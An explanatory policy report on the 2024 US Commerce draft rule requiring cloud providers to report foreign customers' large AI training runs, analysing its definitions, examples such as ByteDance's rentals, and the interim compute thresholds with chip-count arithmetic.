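# The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers report foreign customers training large AI models

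## What Commerce proposed in January 2024

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce published a draft regulation that would have made American cloud companies report to the government any foreign customers using rented computers to train large AI models of a kind that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. The draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. Most of it concerns how cloud companies check who their foreign customers are. Only section 7.308 contains the duty to report AI training, which has never been in force.

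### Rented computers and training runs

A company that needs an enormous amount of computing for two months will often rent it. The basic form of this rental is called infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. The customer pays for processing, storage or networks and can run whatever software it likes on them, including its choice of operating system, while the provider keeps control of the hardware. Other cloud services give the customer less choice. Someone who reads email in a web browser, for example, is also using another company's servers, but only to run the program that company picked.

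BIS used a broad definition that covered free trials, "virtual" machines, which are slices of a physical computer shared with other tenants, and "bare-metal" servers, which one customer has to itself. BIS also meant to include services that most people would not think of as renting a computer, such as content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. It excluded domain name registration because registrars supply no computing. When BIS first sought views in 2021, some companies had asked for a narrower definition because they feared a broad one would cover firms that sell only finished software or programming platforms over the internet.

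A customer can use such a machine to train an AI model. Training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what output it produces from a given input. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this across a body of data that may run to trillions of words. Commerce defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using ...", as reproduced in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Read literally, the definition covers a student's homework exercise as well as the largest commercial project. The rule addresses size separately, in its test for which models count.

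The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of operations it performs. An operation is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on whole numbers (an integer operation) or on numbers that can have a fractional part (a floating-point operation). This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second.

There are two common ways to estimate the total number of operations. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. As a rule of thumb, training one of today's language models takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 operations, or 6 × 10^22. The second uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. A thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion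 operations per second for 30 days perform about 10^24 operations in total. The customer knows the figures for the first calculation, and the cloud company has at least some of the figures for the second.

### What worried the government

BIS began with a problem older than AI. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to steal trade secrets and personal data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Rented servers appeal to hackers because they are disposable. By the time investigators trace an attack to one server, the attacker may have dropped it and signed up for another. Resellers make attackers even harder to trace. If a foreign firm buys American computing in bulk and resells it without asking for customers' names, a court order served on the American company may reveal only the reseller's name.

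The 2024 draft added a second concern, that a foreign actor could rent a large cluster to train a model for use in attacks. The model could assist with attacks or automate parts of them, for example by searching software for flaws. BIS said attacks had already been launched from rented servers, but it described the training of attack models on them only as a possibility. It cited that possibility as a reason to find out who was behind large training runs, which is a more modest aim than stopping them.

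Another concern at the time was China's remote access to advanced chips. The United States had restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, but export controls traditionally apply when a chip crosses a border, and renting computing power doesn't move any chips. An engineer in Shanghai can log in to a data centre in Virginia and train a model on hardware that the engineer's employer could not lawfully import. Security Magazine reported that policymakers had this gap in mind, as the chip controls had been somewhat effective but China could still reach the computing power remotely. Commerce nevertheless wrote the draft around cyberattacks, and the legal test in section 7.308 concerns a model's usefulness for them. BIS addressed the gap more directly in November 2026 with an export rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*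 (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres serving certain foreign companies.

### Two presidents, two orders

The proposed rule has two sources. The first is Executive Order 13984, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term. He relied chiefly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate dealings with foreigners. President Obama had declared the emergency in this case in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad.

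In *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, issued the day Trump signed the order, O'Brien (2021) called the easy availability of American cloud infrastructure a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" that the order would close. The order directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records on them. It also authorised the Secretary of Commerce to forbid or restrict accounts where a foreign country had a significant number of people using American IaaS for malicious cyber activity or selling it to those who did, or where a particular foreign person had shown a pattern of such conduct. Commerce asked for public views in September 2021 and received 21 comments, but it did not publish a draft rule for more than two years.

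In section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden instructed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person used their computers to train a large AI model that could be used for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Each report had to at least identify the foreign person and disclose the qualifying training run, and Commerce could require more. The Secretary also had to determine which technical features put a model in this class, and update them as the technology changed. Providers were to stop supplying any foreign reseller that would not submit its own reports.

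Biden's order had the same legal basis as Trump's. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) notified Congress, under IEEPA, that the new order took further steps on the national emergency declared in 2015. The training reports therefore depended on no AI statute, only on a declaration about hacking made several years before modern language models.

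Commerce published its draft three months later, combining the instructions from both orders. The law firm WSGR described the training-report requirements as the first rules proposed under Biden's AI order. Unlike the rest of the draft, these requirements were new to the public, because the 2021 consultation had covered only Trump's order.

### The duty in outline

The larger part of the draft, the customer identification programme, would have required every American IaaS provider to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses from its foreign customers, verify their identities, and make sure its foreign resellers did the same. A provider with strong security practices could have applied for an exemption from those checks, but the exemption would not have covered the reports required by section 7.308.

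Section 7.308 would require a cloud provider to report a deal to Commerce when the deal meets three conditions. First, it is with a foreign person or on behalf of one, meaning any individual or organisation that does not count as a US person under the draft's definitions. Second, it is a covered transaction, which means that it results or could result in the training of a covered model. A covered model is a large model with capabilities that someone could use in cyberattacks, and Biden's order supplied an interim threshold until Commerce set its own technical conditions. Third, the provider knows this. As in export-control law, being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. The provider would then have 15 calendar days to file a report describing the customer and the training run. A foreign reseller would apply the same conditions but send its report to the American provider, which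 would pass it on to Commerce.

Section 7.308 required providers to report foreign customers' large training runs but gave Commerce no power to forbid a reported run. BIS could ask for more information where it saw a risk to national security. A separate part of the draft, which carried out Trump's order, let Commerce block customers involved in malicious cyber activity, but training a large model would not have met that test. A provider that failed to report could have faced IEEPA's penalties: a civil fine of $250,000 (more after adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and up to 20 years in prison for an individual who wilfully broke the rule.

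### Where the proposal stands

Public comment closed on 29 April 2024. A proposed rule is not binding until the agency finalizes it, so no provider has ever had to file a report with Commerce under section 7.308.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110. This removed the instruction to propose training reports, along with their minimum contents, the task of deciding which models count, and the interim threshold. It also removed the separate instruction, in section 4.2(d), that providers make their foreign resellers verify customers. The revocation left section 7.308 without the authority that BIS had cited for it, but did not by itself withdraw the draft regulation. An agency normally does that by publishing a notice.

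Executive Order 13984, by contrast, is Trump's own, from his first term. It still supports rules on verifying foreign customers, keeping records about them, exempting providers with good security, and restricting accounts linked to malicious activity. It may also support some checks on a reseller's customers, because it covers foreign "sub-lessees" as well as lessees. But it doesn't mention AI training. Commerce could try to argue that a report on a training run is a kind of customer record, though in 2024 BIS based the reports only on section 4.2(c) of the AI order. A new order would be simpler. The emergency behind both orders was still in effect in January 2025, when the White House's message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, transmitted another order under it and listed Executive Order 13984 among the earlier steps.

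It is harder to tell whether Commerce still plans to act on the draft. The rule was on the BIS regulatory agenda at the end of 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). It is missing from the highlights of the next agenda in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), which do include a separate proposal for reports on the development of advanced AI models and computing clusters. The omission is weak evidence that Commerce has dropped the rule, since highlights can leave things out.

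BIS had classed the draft as a "significant" regulatory action, so a final version would ordinarily have to pass White House review before publication. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's register of rules awaiting that review, listed 187 pending items, with entries up to 4 December 2026. The draft, numbered 0694-AJ35, was not among them, and the only BIS rule listed concerned equipment for separating lithium isotopes. The draft's absence is not a formal withdrawal, but it is most likely dormant.

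## Which cloud deals would have to be reported

Section 7.301 of the draft defines who is foreign and what counts as a deal. Section 7.308(b) combines these definitions in the term "covered transaction" and adds four short examples, which are clearer than the text they illustrate.

### Who counts as foreign

BIS treated everyone except US persons as foreign. US persons are American citizens, lawful permanent residents, organisations formed under federal or state law (including their foreign branches), and "any person located in the United States".

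The test depends on legal status and location, which can give odd results. A Chinese citizen studying in Boston is a US person while there. So is an American engineer who has lived in Shenzhen for twenty years. A company incorporated in Delaware is a US person even if a Chinese group owns all of it. A hospital in Leeds and a front company for a hostile intelligence service are both foreign persons, so the same rules would apply to both. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud companies, objected that BIS had not limited "foreign person" to customers who might pose a security risk. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin was less concerned, saying that a report would not imply that the customer meant harm, because the duty to report depended on what the model could do.

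BIS also took into account a customer's beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise "substantial control" over the customer or who own or control at least 25 per cent of it. Because only individuals qualify, a provider would have to trace any chain of holding companies to the people who own or control it. BIS left "substantial control" undefined and asked for comments on it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and data centres, complained that a provider could not establish who owned an American company without demanding unpublished ownership records every time.

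If the provider determines that the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, none of the rules apply to the account, including section 7.308.

### What counts as a deal

The draft defines a transaction as any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed". This includes payments for services, investments, mergers and takeovers. The definition's final clause, on arrangements designed to evade the rules, refers only to section 7.307, under which Commerce could block customers involved in cyberattacks, and not to the training reports. This probably matters little, since a deal designed to avoid a report would normally involve a transfer of value anyway.

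The transaction has to be "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. BIS did not define these words, but their ordinary meanings cover a foreign company that rents the machines itself, pays an American company to train a model for it, or has an agent or affiliate hold the account. If the proposal had covered only the first arrangement, a foreign developer could have avoided a report by finding an American company to sign the contract.

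The last element is that the transaction "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. BIS went further here than Biden's order instructed, which was to require a report when a foreign person transacts with a provider "to train" such a model. Under BIS's wording, a deal can meet this element if it makes such training possible, even if the customer has another purpose in mind.

### The four examples

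In the first of BIS's examples, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's computers, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions. This is the ordinary kind of covered transaction, and it counts as one before any training starts.

In the second, an American company buys shares in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing service. The investment is a covered transaction because the American company has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a covered model. Deals like this are common, and a rule that covered only rental payments would have missed them. Allison and Triolo (2024) noted in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that many leading AI developers rely on cloud companies to subsidise their research with computing credits.

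In the third example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the planned model does not meet the conditions. After training begins, the company adjusts the procedure or learns something new about the model's capabilities, and now has reason to believe that the model will meet them. The transaction "becomes" covered at that point. This is hard to reconcile with the rule's wording, which refers to "a development or update in the arrangements". A changed training procedure might be such an update, but discovering that the model is better than expected at finding software flaws does not change the arrangements. BIS still treated such a discovery as enough to make the transaction covered.

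In the fourth example, an American company, Corporation A, trains a covered model for a foreign client on machines housed in a facility that another company, Corporation C, owns. BIS made Corporation A responsible for the report. Data centre owners often supply only space, power and cooling, and those that do have no obvious way to know what the machines are doing.

BIS tied the first two examples to deals covered from the outset and the third to deals that become covered later. The law firm Nixon Peabody's summary divides these three the same way. BIS did not tie the fourth example to either kind of deal.

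The third and fourth examples also raise a problem that BIS did not address. The duty to report falls on providers, which rent out computing for customers to run their own software. A company that trains a model to order and hands over the result may not count as a provider, unless it is a cloud company that also takes on training work. Suppose a consultancy in Texas, with only American owners, rents a cluster from a large cloud company and trains a model on it for a client in Dubai. The consultancy may not be a provider, and the rules do not cover its account with the cloud company because everyone behind the account is American. If so, nobody reports the deal, although it is plainly "for" a foreign person. BIS seems to have wanted the consultancy to report, but the definitions do not clearly require it to.

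### Subsidiaries, part-owners and exempt providers

Suppose a Chinese company's Californian subsidiary rents a cluster. The subsidiary is a US person, so the deal is not "by" a foreign person. But if the parent company's engineers in Beijing will use the cluster, or the parent will receive the model trained on it, the deal is for or on behalf of a foreign person and is reportable in principle.

The exclusion for all-American accounts complicates this. The Chinese parent cannot be a beneficial owner because it is a company. If no individual holds 25 per cent of the group, the only beneficial owner might be the subsidiary's manager, who lives in California and is therefore a US person. The account would then fall outside the rules even if the model went straight to Beijing, a gap that a final rule could have closed in one sentence. Commerce could reply that the group's chief executive also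 has "substantial control" over the subsidiary, and that one version of the exclusion covers only accounts opened "for use by that U.S. person". But a second version, a few paragraphs later in the draft, has no such limit.

It is less clear whether a provider would have had to report an American customer with a foreign part-owner. Suppose a French citizen living in Paris owns 30 per cent of a Seattle start-up. The investor is a foreign beneficial owner, so the rules still cover the start-up's account, but the start-up does not necessarily train its models on the investor's behalf. However, the draft requires a report to include the name of the "foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", which suggests that BIS expected reports on at least some American companies with foreign owners. A cautious provider would probably have filed a report on the start-up.

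BIS said in its introduction to the draft that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider is not itself a provider. Companies had asked for this in 2021, arguing that Trump's order was about American services, not those of foreign subsidiaries. Foreign branches do count, so an American cloud company that serves Europe through an Irish branch would have to report, but not if it used an Irish subsidiary with its own machines. If the subsidiary instead sold computing obtained through an account with its American parent, it would be a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to require reports from it.

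The exemption for good security practice could have lifted sections 7.302 to 7.305 for a provider, a type of account, a particular customer or a foreign reseller, but not the duty to report. An exempt provider could therefore have stopped the prescribed checks on who its customers and their owners were, even though its duty to report applied only if one of them was foreign.

### ByteDance's rented chips

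The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. Engadget's *TikTok's AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips* later cited a report by the technology news outlet The Information that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was renting servers in the United States from the American company Oracle to train AI models. The servers contained Nvidia's H100 chips, which Nvidia could not sell to ByteDance for use in China.

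Oracle is an American company that rents out computing, so it is a provider. ByteDance is a foreign person, and if an American subsidiary had signed for it, the deal would still have been on its behalf. The rent is a transfer of value. ByteDance was reportedly training models already, so there is no need to argue over what the deal "could" lead to. If any of its models met the technical conditions, the deal would have been a covered transaction. This would be true even if the servers had been in Malaysia, as long as Oracle itself supplied them, rather than a Malaysian subsidiary with its own machines. Section 7.308 would not have stopped the rental, but Commerce would have learned about it from Oracle rather than from the press.

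According to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*, The Information also reported that China Telecom had sought similar arrangements, and that Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about setting up their own data centres in the United States. The proposal would have treated China Telecom's rentals the same way as ByteDance's. It is less certain how it would have treated the data centres. If Alibaba had formed an American subsidiary to run one purely for the group's own use, the subsidiary might have had no customer, and so might not have counted as a provider.

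ByteDance's more recent plans show a larger gap. Reuters' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, described a plan for ByteDance to use Nvidia servers outside China through a company called Aolani Cloud, with hardware that could cost more than $2.5 billion. ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) said that Aolani is based in Singapore and that banks had paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance would use. If Aolani is a Singaporean company renting out its own machines, it is not a US person, even though the chips are American-designed. It would then have had nothing to report, however large a model ByteDance trained on its servers.

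Other Chinese developers have done the same. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), a Chinese business magazine article on the growing risks of using South-East Asian computing power, described a common compromise in which companies train models in rented data centres abroad and run the finished models at home. This was mostly lawful under the export rules of the time. The magazine cited an estimate that contracted data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor had grown from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Section 7.308 would have applied to some of this capacity, since American cloud companies also operate in the region.

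According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026 of gaining access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, possibly for training. Whether the draft would have covered that arrangement depends on who was renting out the chips. The government seems to have had incomplete information about such arrangements. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

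Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had argued in their response to the draft, *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, that requiring reports only from American providers might push developers, well-meaning or not, towards foreign ones. They advised BIS to go ahead with the customer identity rules but delay the AI reporting rules until allies had agreed to similar ones. The Asian rentals show that large foreign alternatives exist, but not that a reporting duty would drive developers to them, since no such duty was ever in force.

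### How early a report should come

The phrase "could result" drew the sharpest criticism of section 7.308(b). SIIA argued that almost any purchase of computing could eventually lead to training a large model, so a provider would have to question nearly every customer. It asked BIS to cover only services whose use "results in" such training. SIIA also attributed the words "any usage of services" to the draft, but the published section 7.308(b) contains only "could result", not those words.

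Others expected the model definition to produce a large number of reports. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the definition was so loose that providers would have to treat every deal involving a foreign customer and any AI model as covered. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* warned that if Commerce defined the models broadly, it might receive reports on nearly every foreign party training one.

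SIIA's objection is partly overstated. A small rental cannot produce a large model, even on a broad reading of "could". Eight chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second perform about 5.5 × 10^20 operations over a 48-hour weekend. That is about a hundredth of the computation needed to train a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards, on a trillion tokens. If the customer later rented ten thousand chips, that would be a new transaction, or a change to the old one, and the provider could report it then.

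The objection is much stronger for customers who rent a great deal of computing without saying why. A foreign bank or weather service with thousands of chips could train a large model on them, even if it has no plans to. The proposal's wording might also cover customers who only use finished models. In November 2026 ChinaTechNews.com relayed a report that ByteDance was in talks to spend about $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, mostly to use OpenAI's models. Using a finished model is not training one, so on an ordinary reading there would be nothing to report. But OpenAI had complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies were collecting its models' answers and training rival models on them, a practice called distillation. The report did not accuse ByteDance of this. Still, BIS did not write that the training had to take place on the provider's own computers, so a lawyer reading the text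 literally could argue that selling access to a model "could result" in the training of another model elsewhere.

Some vagueness is acceptable because a late report is much less useful. A large training run can last for months. If Commerce learns about it when the customer signs, officials have time to identify the customer and ask questions before the model exists. Once training is over, the customer can copy the weights to a computer in another country, and closing the account achieves little. Allison and Triolo saw the rule as a way for the government to see who was training the most advanced models, where, and on what hardware. They also thought officials could answer the complaint that the rule was too broad by pointing out that, at first, only a handful of foreign companies had the money and skill to train such models.

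That answer works only if Commerce sets a high threshold for which models count. Even then it does not justify "could result", because BIS did not need the phrase to get early notice. Its definition of a transaction already includes proposed deals, and it had a separate provision for deals that change later. In each of BIS's examples, the American company knows the model's specifications or has reason to believe that the foreign company will train a covered model. The rule could have covered deals in which the customer plans to train such a model or the provider has good reason to expect it. SIIA's wording is too narrow, since a provider might plausibly argue that a deal has not "resulted in" training until the run is under way.

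BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, noted that the draft rule covered foreign governments as well as private companies, and suggested that Commerce exempt governments that posed less risk. Under the draft, providers would have had to report a Canadian ministry training a large model on American servers just as they would an unknown company. Commerce would have lost little information by exempting friendly governments, because it could ask them directly. But the exemption would have spared providers few reports, because their foreign customers are mostly businesses. An exemption for private companies in friendly countries would have removed many more reports, but it would have been easier to abuse, because a developer in a country that Commerce distrusted could set up a company in one that it trusted.

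## Which AI models would count: the interim computing threshold

Providers would have had to report a deal with a foreign customer only if it could lead to the training of a covered model. BIS defined these models in two sentences in section 7.301. The first describes what the models can do, and the second leaves the details to rules that Commerce would publish later. Neither gives an amount of computing power, so a provider would have had to look for one in Biden's order.

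### The definition in section 7.301

Under the first sentence of the definition, a model must have either "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or some other "technical parameters of concern". It must also have capabilities that someone could use to aid or automate parts of a malicious cyber activity. BIS's examples were social engineering (tricking people into handing over passwords or access), finding software flaws, flooding a service with traffic until it fails, corrupting data, choosing targets, producing or spreading disinformation, and controlling hacked machines remotely.

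The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from Biden's order, and BIS copied its definition. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without labels written by people, and is useful in many contexts. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights). It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model would still meet the definition if its developer added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests.

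The draft's only indication of a model's size is "tens of billions" of parameters, and models that large are now common. BIS did not define "technical parameters of concern." BSA called that phrase imprecise and said Commerce had not shown that the number of parameters is a good measure of risk.

Under the second sentence, a model counts if it meets technical conditions that Commerce publishes as "interpretive rules" in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An interpretive rule states how an agency reads a law or regulation, and the agency can normally issue one without asking for public comment. BIS wrote that the Secretary's determination would be "a binding interpretation" of the definition, although interpretive rules do not usually bind the public. The conditions "may include" the computing power used to pre-train a model, so BIS had not committed to using computing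 power as the measure.

The second sentence says that a model counts "if" it meets the published conditions, but not "only if". A cautious lawyer might therefore worry that a model could fall short of the conditions and still count because it matches the description in the first sentence. BIS probably meant the conditions to be the whole test, since it described them as an interpretation of what a covered model is. Otherwise, providers would have to judge the hacking abilities of models that did not exist yet, which would be nearly unworkable.

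If the conditions are the whole test, though, part of BIS's third example makes sense only if Commerce planned to add conditions based on capabilities, such as scores on hacking tests. In that example, a deal becomes reportable when a company training a model for a foreign client gains "new insights about the model's capabilities". If the conditions concerned only computing power, discovering that the model was unexpectedly good at finding software flaws would not make the deal reportable.

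### Disinformation in a list of cyberattacks

The draft's definition of "malicious cyber-enabled activities" is narrower than its list of worrying capabilities. It covers unauthorised activities meant to compromise or impair the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of computer systems, networks, the infrastructure they control, or the information on them. Stealing files breaches confidentiality, altering bank records damages integrity, and taking a hospital's network offline affects availability.

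BIS listed "disinformation or misinformation generation and/or propagation" as an aspect of malicious cyber activity, although a false news story posted from an ordinary social media account doesn't compromise any network or data. Misinformation fits the category especially badly, because the word usually includes falsehoods spread by people who believe them, and those people aren't seeking to compromise anything.

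The two texts could be reconciled on the grounds that false text can aid an attack, as when a forged message from a company's IT department persuades an employee to click on a malicious link, but the list already includes social engineering separately. The mismatch may simply result from haste, since Biden's order gave Commerce 90 days to propose the rule and the draft appeared on the 91st.

Almost any language model can write a false news story, so if the proposal's list of capabilities alone decided which models counted, nearly all of them would. A foreign customer training a modest chatbot would be treated the same as one training a system to break into power stations. In practice, a threshold for the amount of computing used in training would have narrowed the group.

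### The interim threshold

Section 4.2(c)(iii) of Executive Order 14110 supplied such a test for the period before Commerce made its first determination (Federal Register, 2023). A model had to require more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" of computing power. It also had to be trained on a cluster of machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI".

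As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 500 billion weights trained on 34 trillion tokens would just meet the first condition. The second condition required the machines to be "transitively connected", meaning that each could reach every other through a chain of links, without a direct cable. Clusters built for training large models generally have links faster than 100 gigabits per second, so the network speed requirement would rarely have ruled them out. It would mainly have excluded ordinary servers in the same building.

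A training run by a foreign customer of a cloud company had to meet both conditions to count. Section 4.2(b) of the same order used almost identical figures for American AI developers and owners of computing clusters, but applied them separately. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations triggered one kind of report, and having a large enough cluster triggered another. Section 4.2(b) also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The White House left this threshold out of the test for foreign customers, which makes sense because such models have no obvious use in hacking.

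BIS did not copy the interim threshold into its draft. This made little difference while Biden's order was in force, because the order's threshold would have applied until Commerce published its own conditions. Now that Trump has revoked the order, a final version of section 7.308 without an accompanying interpretive rule would leave providers with only the verbal description of which models count, and no computing threshold.

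It is also unclear which operations count, because developers train modern language models in stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, separates pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from later reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. BIS's suggested condition mentioned only pre-training. The interim threshold has no such limit, and BIS's definition of a training run covers both stages. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed 10^26 under the order, but not under a condition that counted only pre-training.

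Adapting an existing model raises a similar question. Suppose a foreign company downloads a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses 500 rented chips to make it better at hacking. The model's full training history exceeds 10^26 operations, but the customer's own run used only a tiny fraction of that. Either way, the provider would have had nothing to report, because 500 chips fall far short of the cluster condition's 10^20 operations per second.

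### How many chips it takes

As a formula, the estimate of a training run's operations from its hardware is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how to estimate utilisation from a chip's clock speed and a counter that records how busy its matrix-calculation units are. The examples below assume 40 per cent, a plausible figure for a large training run.

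NVIDIA lists its H100, the chip that ByteDance reportedly rented from Oracle, at a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing centre's page on the chip, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the figure without sparsity is half as large. With sparsity, the chip skips calculations involving weights that are zero in a regular pattern, but the advertised speed still counts them. Training ordinarily uses dense arithmetic, which skips nothing, so the relevant peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second.

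Dividing 10^20 by that speed gives about 101,000 chips, the smallest H100 cluster that meets the cluster condition. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

A customer with 20,000 H100s can do the same amount of training and could end up with an identical model. During training, its chips together perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second, so they reach 10^26 operations after about 146 days. But the cluster's peak speed is 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a fifth of what the order required, so the provider does not have to report the run.

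Both customers use about 70 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, each would pay roughly $140 million, so the smaller cluster takes longer but costs no more. If competition made an extra four months unacceptable, a developer could stay below the threshold by using 100,000 chips instead of 101,100, and would finish only about eight hours later. It could also divide the run between two data centres with 60,000 chips each, though slower links between the sites would probably make training less efficient.

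The threshold was very high for its time. ByteDance's reported rental would have met it only if Oracle had supplied around 101,000 H100s on one site. xAI's Colossus 1, the largest AI data centre when it opened in August 2024, reportedly started with 100,000, so it would have fallen just short of the threshold when measured in dense 16-bit arithmetic.

All of this assumes that the "cluster" is the part of the data centre that the customer rents. The White House did not specify this, and the wording could also cover a larger group of chips. Suppose the customer's 20,000 chips are in a building with 180,000 others, all on the same network. The cluster could then be all 200,000 chips, even though somebody else is using most of them. That would meet the cluster condition and make the 146-day run reportable. The first reading is more natural if the aim is to identify customers with exceptional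 resources. The second prevents customers from avoiding a report by renting slightly less, but it makes the duty to report depend on how many chips the provider has in the building.

The choice between these readings has become more important as data centres have grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. That is roughly a ninefold increase by June 2026. If the whole site counts, the cluster condition will exclude fewer and fewer runs at the largest data centres.

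### Newer chips and shorter numbers

The order also counts "integer or floating-point operations" alike, without specifying their precision, meaning how many bits the computer uses to store each number. 16-bit numbers are more exact, but chips can calculate much faster with 8-bit numbers, and developers have learned to do more of their training with them.

This matters a lot for Nvidia's current Rubin chip. Nvidia gives its dense training speed as 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 1.75 × 10^16 with 8-bit numbers and 3.5 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers. The table applies the interim threshold to both chips. Its last two columns are for a cluster of 20,000 chips, again with 40 per cent utilisation, although a real run may not reach that utilisation at lower precision.

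| Chip and precision | Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second | Days for 20,000 chips to reach 10^26 | Do 20,000 chips meet the cluster condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | 146 | No |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,500 | 73 | No |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 25,000 | 36 | No |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5,700 | 8 | Yes |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2,900 | 4 | Yes |

Meeting the cluster condition could take 25,000 Rubin chips or fewer than 3,000, depending on which figure counts as the "theoretical maximum". A 100-megawatt data centre can run about 40,000 Rubin chips, according to NVIDIA's specifications, so the stricter reading would cover clusters drawing about 7 megawatts or more, while the looser one would cover only those drawing more than 60. Two providers acting in good faith could therefore disagree about whether identical rentals meet the condition.

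The phrase "for training AI" excludes speeds that a chip reaches only when running finished models, such as the higher 4-bit speed that NVIDIA lists for that purpose. But NVIDIA also lists a 4-bit speed for training. Since the order refers to the cluster's theoretical maximum, a literal reader would use that speed even if the customer planned to train entirely with 16-bit numbers. Commerce would have had to decide whether this was the intended result, and could have settled the question with one sentence in an interpretive rule.

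Precision has less effect on the first condition. Training a given model on a given amount of data takes about the same number of operations whether each number has 4 bits or 16, so the estimate based on weights and tokens does not change. Precision does change how quickly the chips perform those operations.

For some clusters, the choice of numerical precision doesn't affect whether they meet the condition. The cluster of 20,000 H100s would not meet it even with 8-bit numbers and sparsity, which give an advertised peak of about 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second. NVIDIA and a Japanese company, Noetra, are planning a cluster of 27,500 Rubin chips for Japan's national AI infrastructure, which would reach 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second even with 16-bit numbers. This single national project, using current chips, would therefore meet a condition that the world's largest AI data centre narrowly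 missed in 2024.

### The September 2024 thresholds for American developers

Eight months after the cloud draft, BIS proposed reporting requirements for American companies that develop large models or own large clusters. The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), carried out section 4.2(a) of Biden's order under a different law, the Defense Production Act. It was more precise about several points that the interim threshold left open.

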